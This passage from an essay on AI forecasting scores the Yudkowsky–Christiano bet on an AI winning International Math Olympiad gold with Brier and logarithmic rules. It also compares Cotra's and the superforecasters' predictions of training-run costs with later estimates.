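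Christiano had begun with a lower figure and raised it after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. In a later comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he hoped they would settle the bet on the simple question of whether an AI built before the contest could win gold.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. The programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's Alexander Wei, who said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI ran the test itself, but the result satisfies Christiano's wording, so Yudkowsky won the bet.

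Two standard rules measure by how much. If a forecaster gives probability p to something that happens, the scores are

Brier: (1 − p)<sup>2</sup>

logarithmic: −log<sub>2</sub> p

and for something that doesn't happen, p changes places with 1 − p. Lower scores are better under both rules. The table adds the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, who gave an AI gold by 2025 at least a 5% chance. It treats everyone's limit as their actual forecast.

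| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Logarithmic score if no AI had won gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 2.64 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 3.64 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Superforecasters | 5% | 0.90 | 4.32 bits | 0.07 bits |

Yudkowsky beat Christiano by one bit, because he gave twice the probability to what happened. They had agreed in advance to stake "1 bit of epistemic credit". If you had thought them equally likely to be the better forecaster of AI, you should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If there had been no gold, Christiano would have gained only 0.13 bits, because both had thought a gold unlikely. Both scored poorly for the same reason. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have got a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than either of theirs.

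Luck also played some part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the contest usually has two hard problems but had only one in 2025, which the AI systems failed to solve. Only one other contest since 2000 had five comparably easy problems. Epoch AI regards solving them as more a gain in reliability than a new ability. Christiano had expected to learn more from a gold medal, and wrote beforehand that it might raise his probability of TAI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

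The bet is also a poor test of explicit models against trained judgment. Christiano advised Cotra, but he didn't get his 8% from Bio Anchors, which doesn't cover mathematics contests. He looked at some evidence and made a guess, as Yudkowsky presumably did. One critic at the time wanted them to find an event that Yudkowsky thought more likely than not and Christiano didn't, since a confident prediction would have tested Yudkowsky's view better than a long shot.

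### The price of a training run

The second shared question, the cost of the largest training run, does involve an output of careful modelling. Cotra assumed that the most expensive run up to 2025 would cost $1 billion, whereas the superforecasters predicted in 2022 that the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050.

A comment on *Takeoff speeds update* cites Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about $400 million to train GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. By that estimate, Cotra's figure was too high by a factor of 2.5 and the superforecasters' too low by a factor of 11. OpenAI had already spent more than the superforecasters expected anyone to spend in 2050.

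The comparison depends on what counts as the cost of a run. According to the same comment, OpenAI spent a total of $7 billion on computation in 2024, so the final run accounted for only about 6% of that. If the experiments leading up to the run are included, its cost could be several billion dollars, and Cotra's forecast was also too low. The superforecasters were less accurate than Cotra under either definition.

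They forecast algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra did, though they too expected it to be slower than Epoch AI measured. Together, their answers made the model's date later, although its original date was already too late by most current estimates.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, commissioned forecasts that also greatly underestimated AI progress. Another participant in the 2025 discussion thought that users of Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting sites, had done better than the superforecasters on AI, perhaps because many of those users work in the field or worry about it.

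The superforecasters had the kind of track record that Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for. They had earned it by predicting world events, where they could often start from how similar situations had turned out. In 2022, training costs had only a short history, in which they had risen steeply, and the superforecasters predicted that the growth would slow almost immediately. Cotra expected developers to keep spending because she had a theory of what they would gain from the computation.
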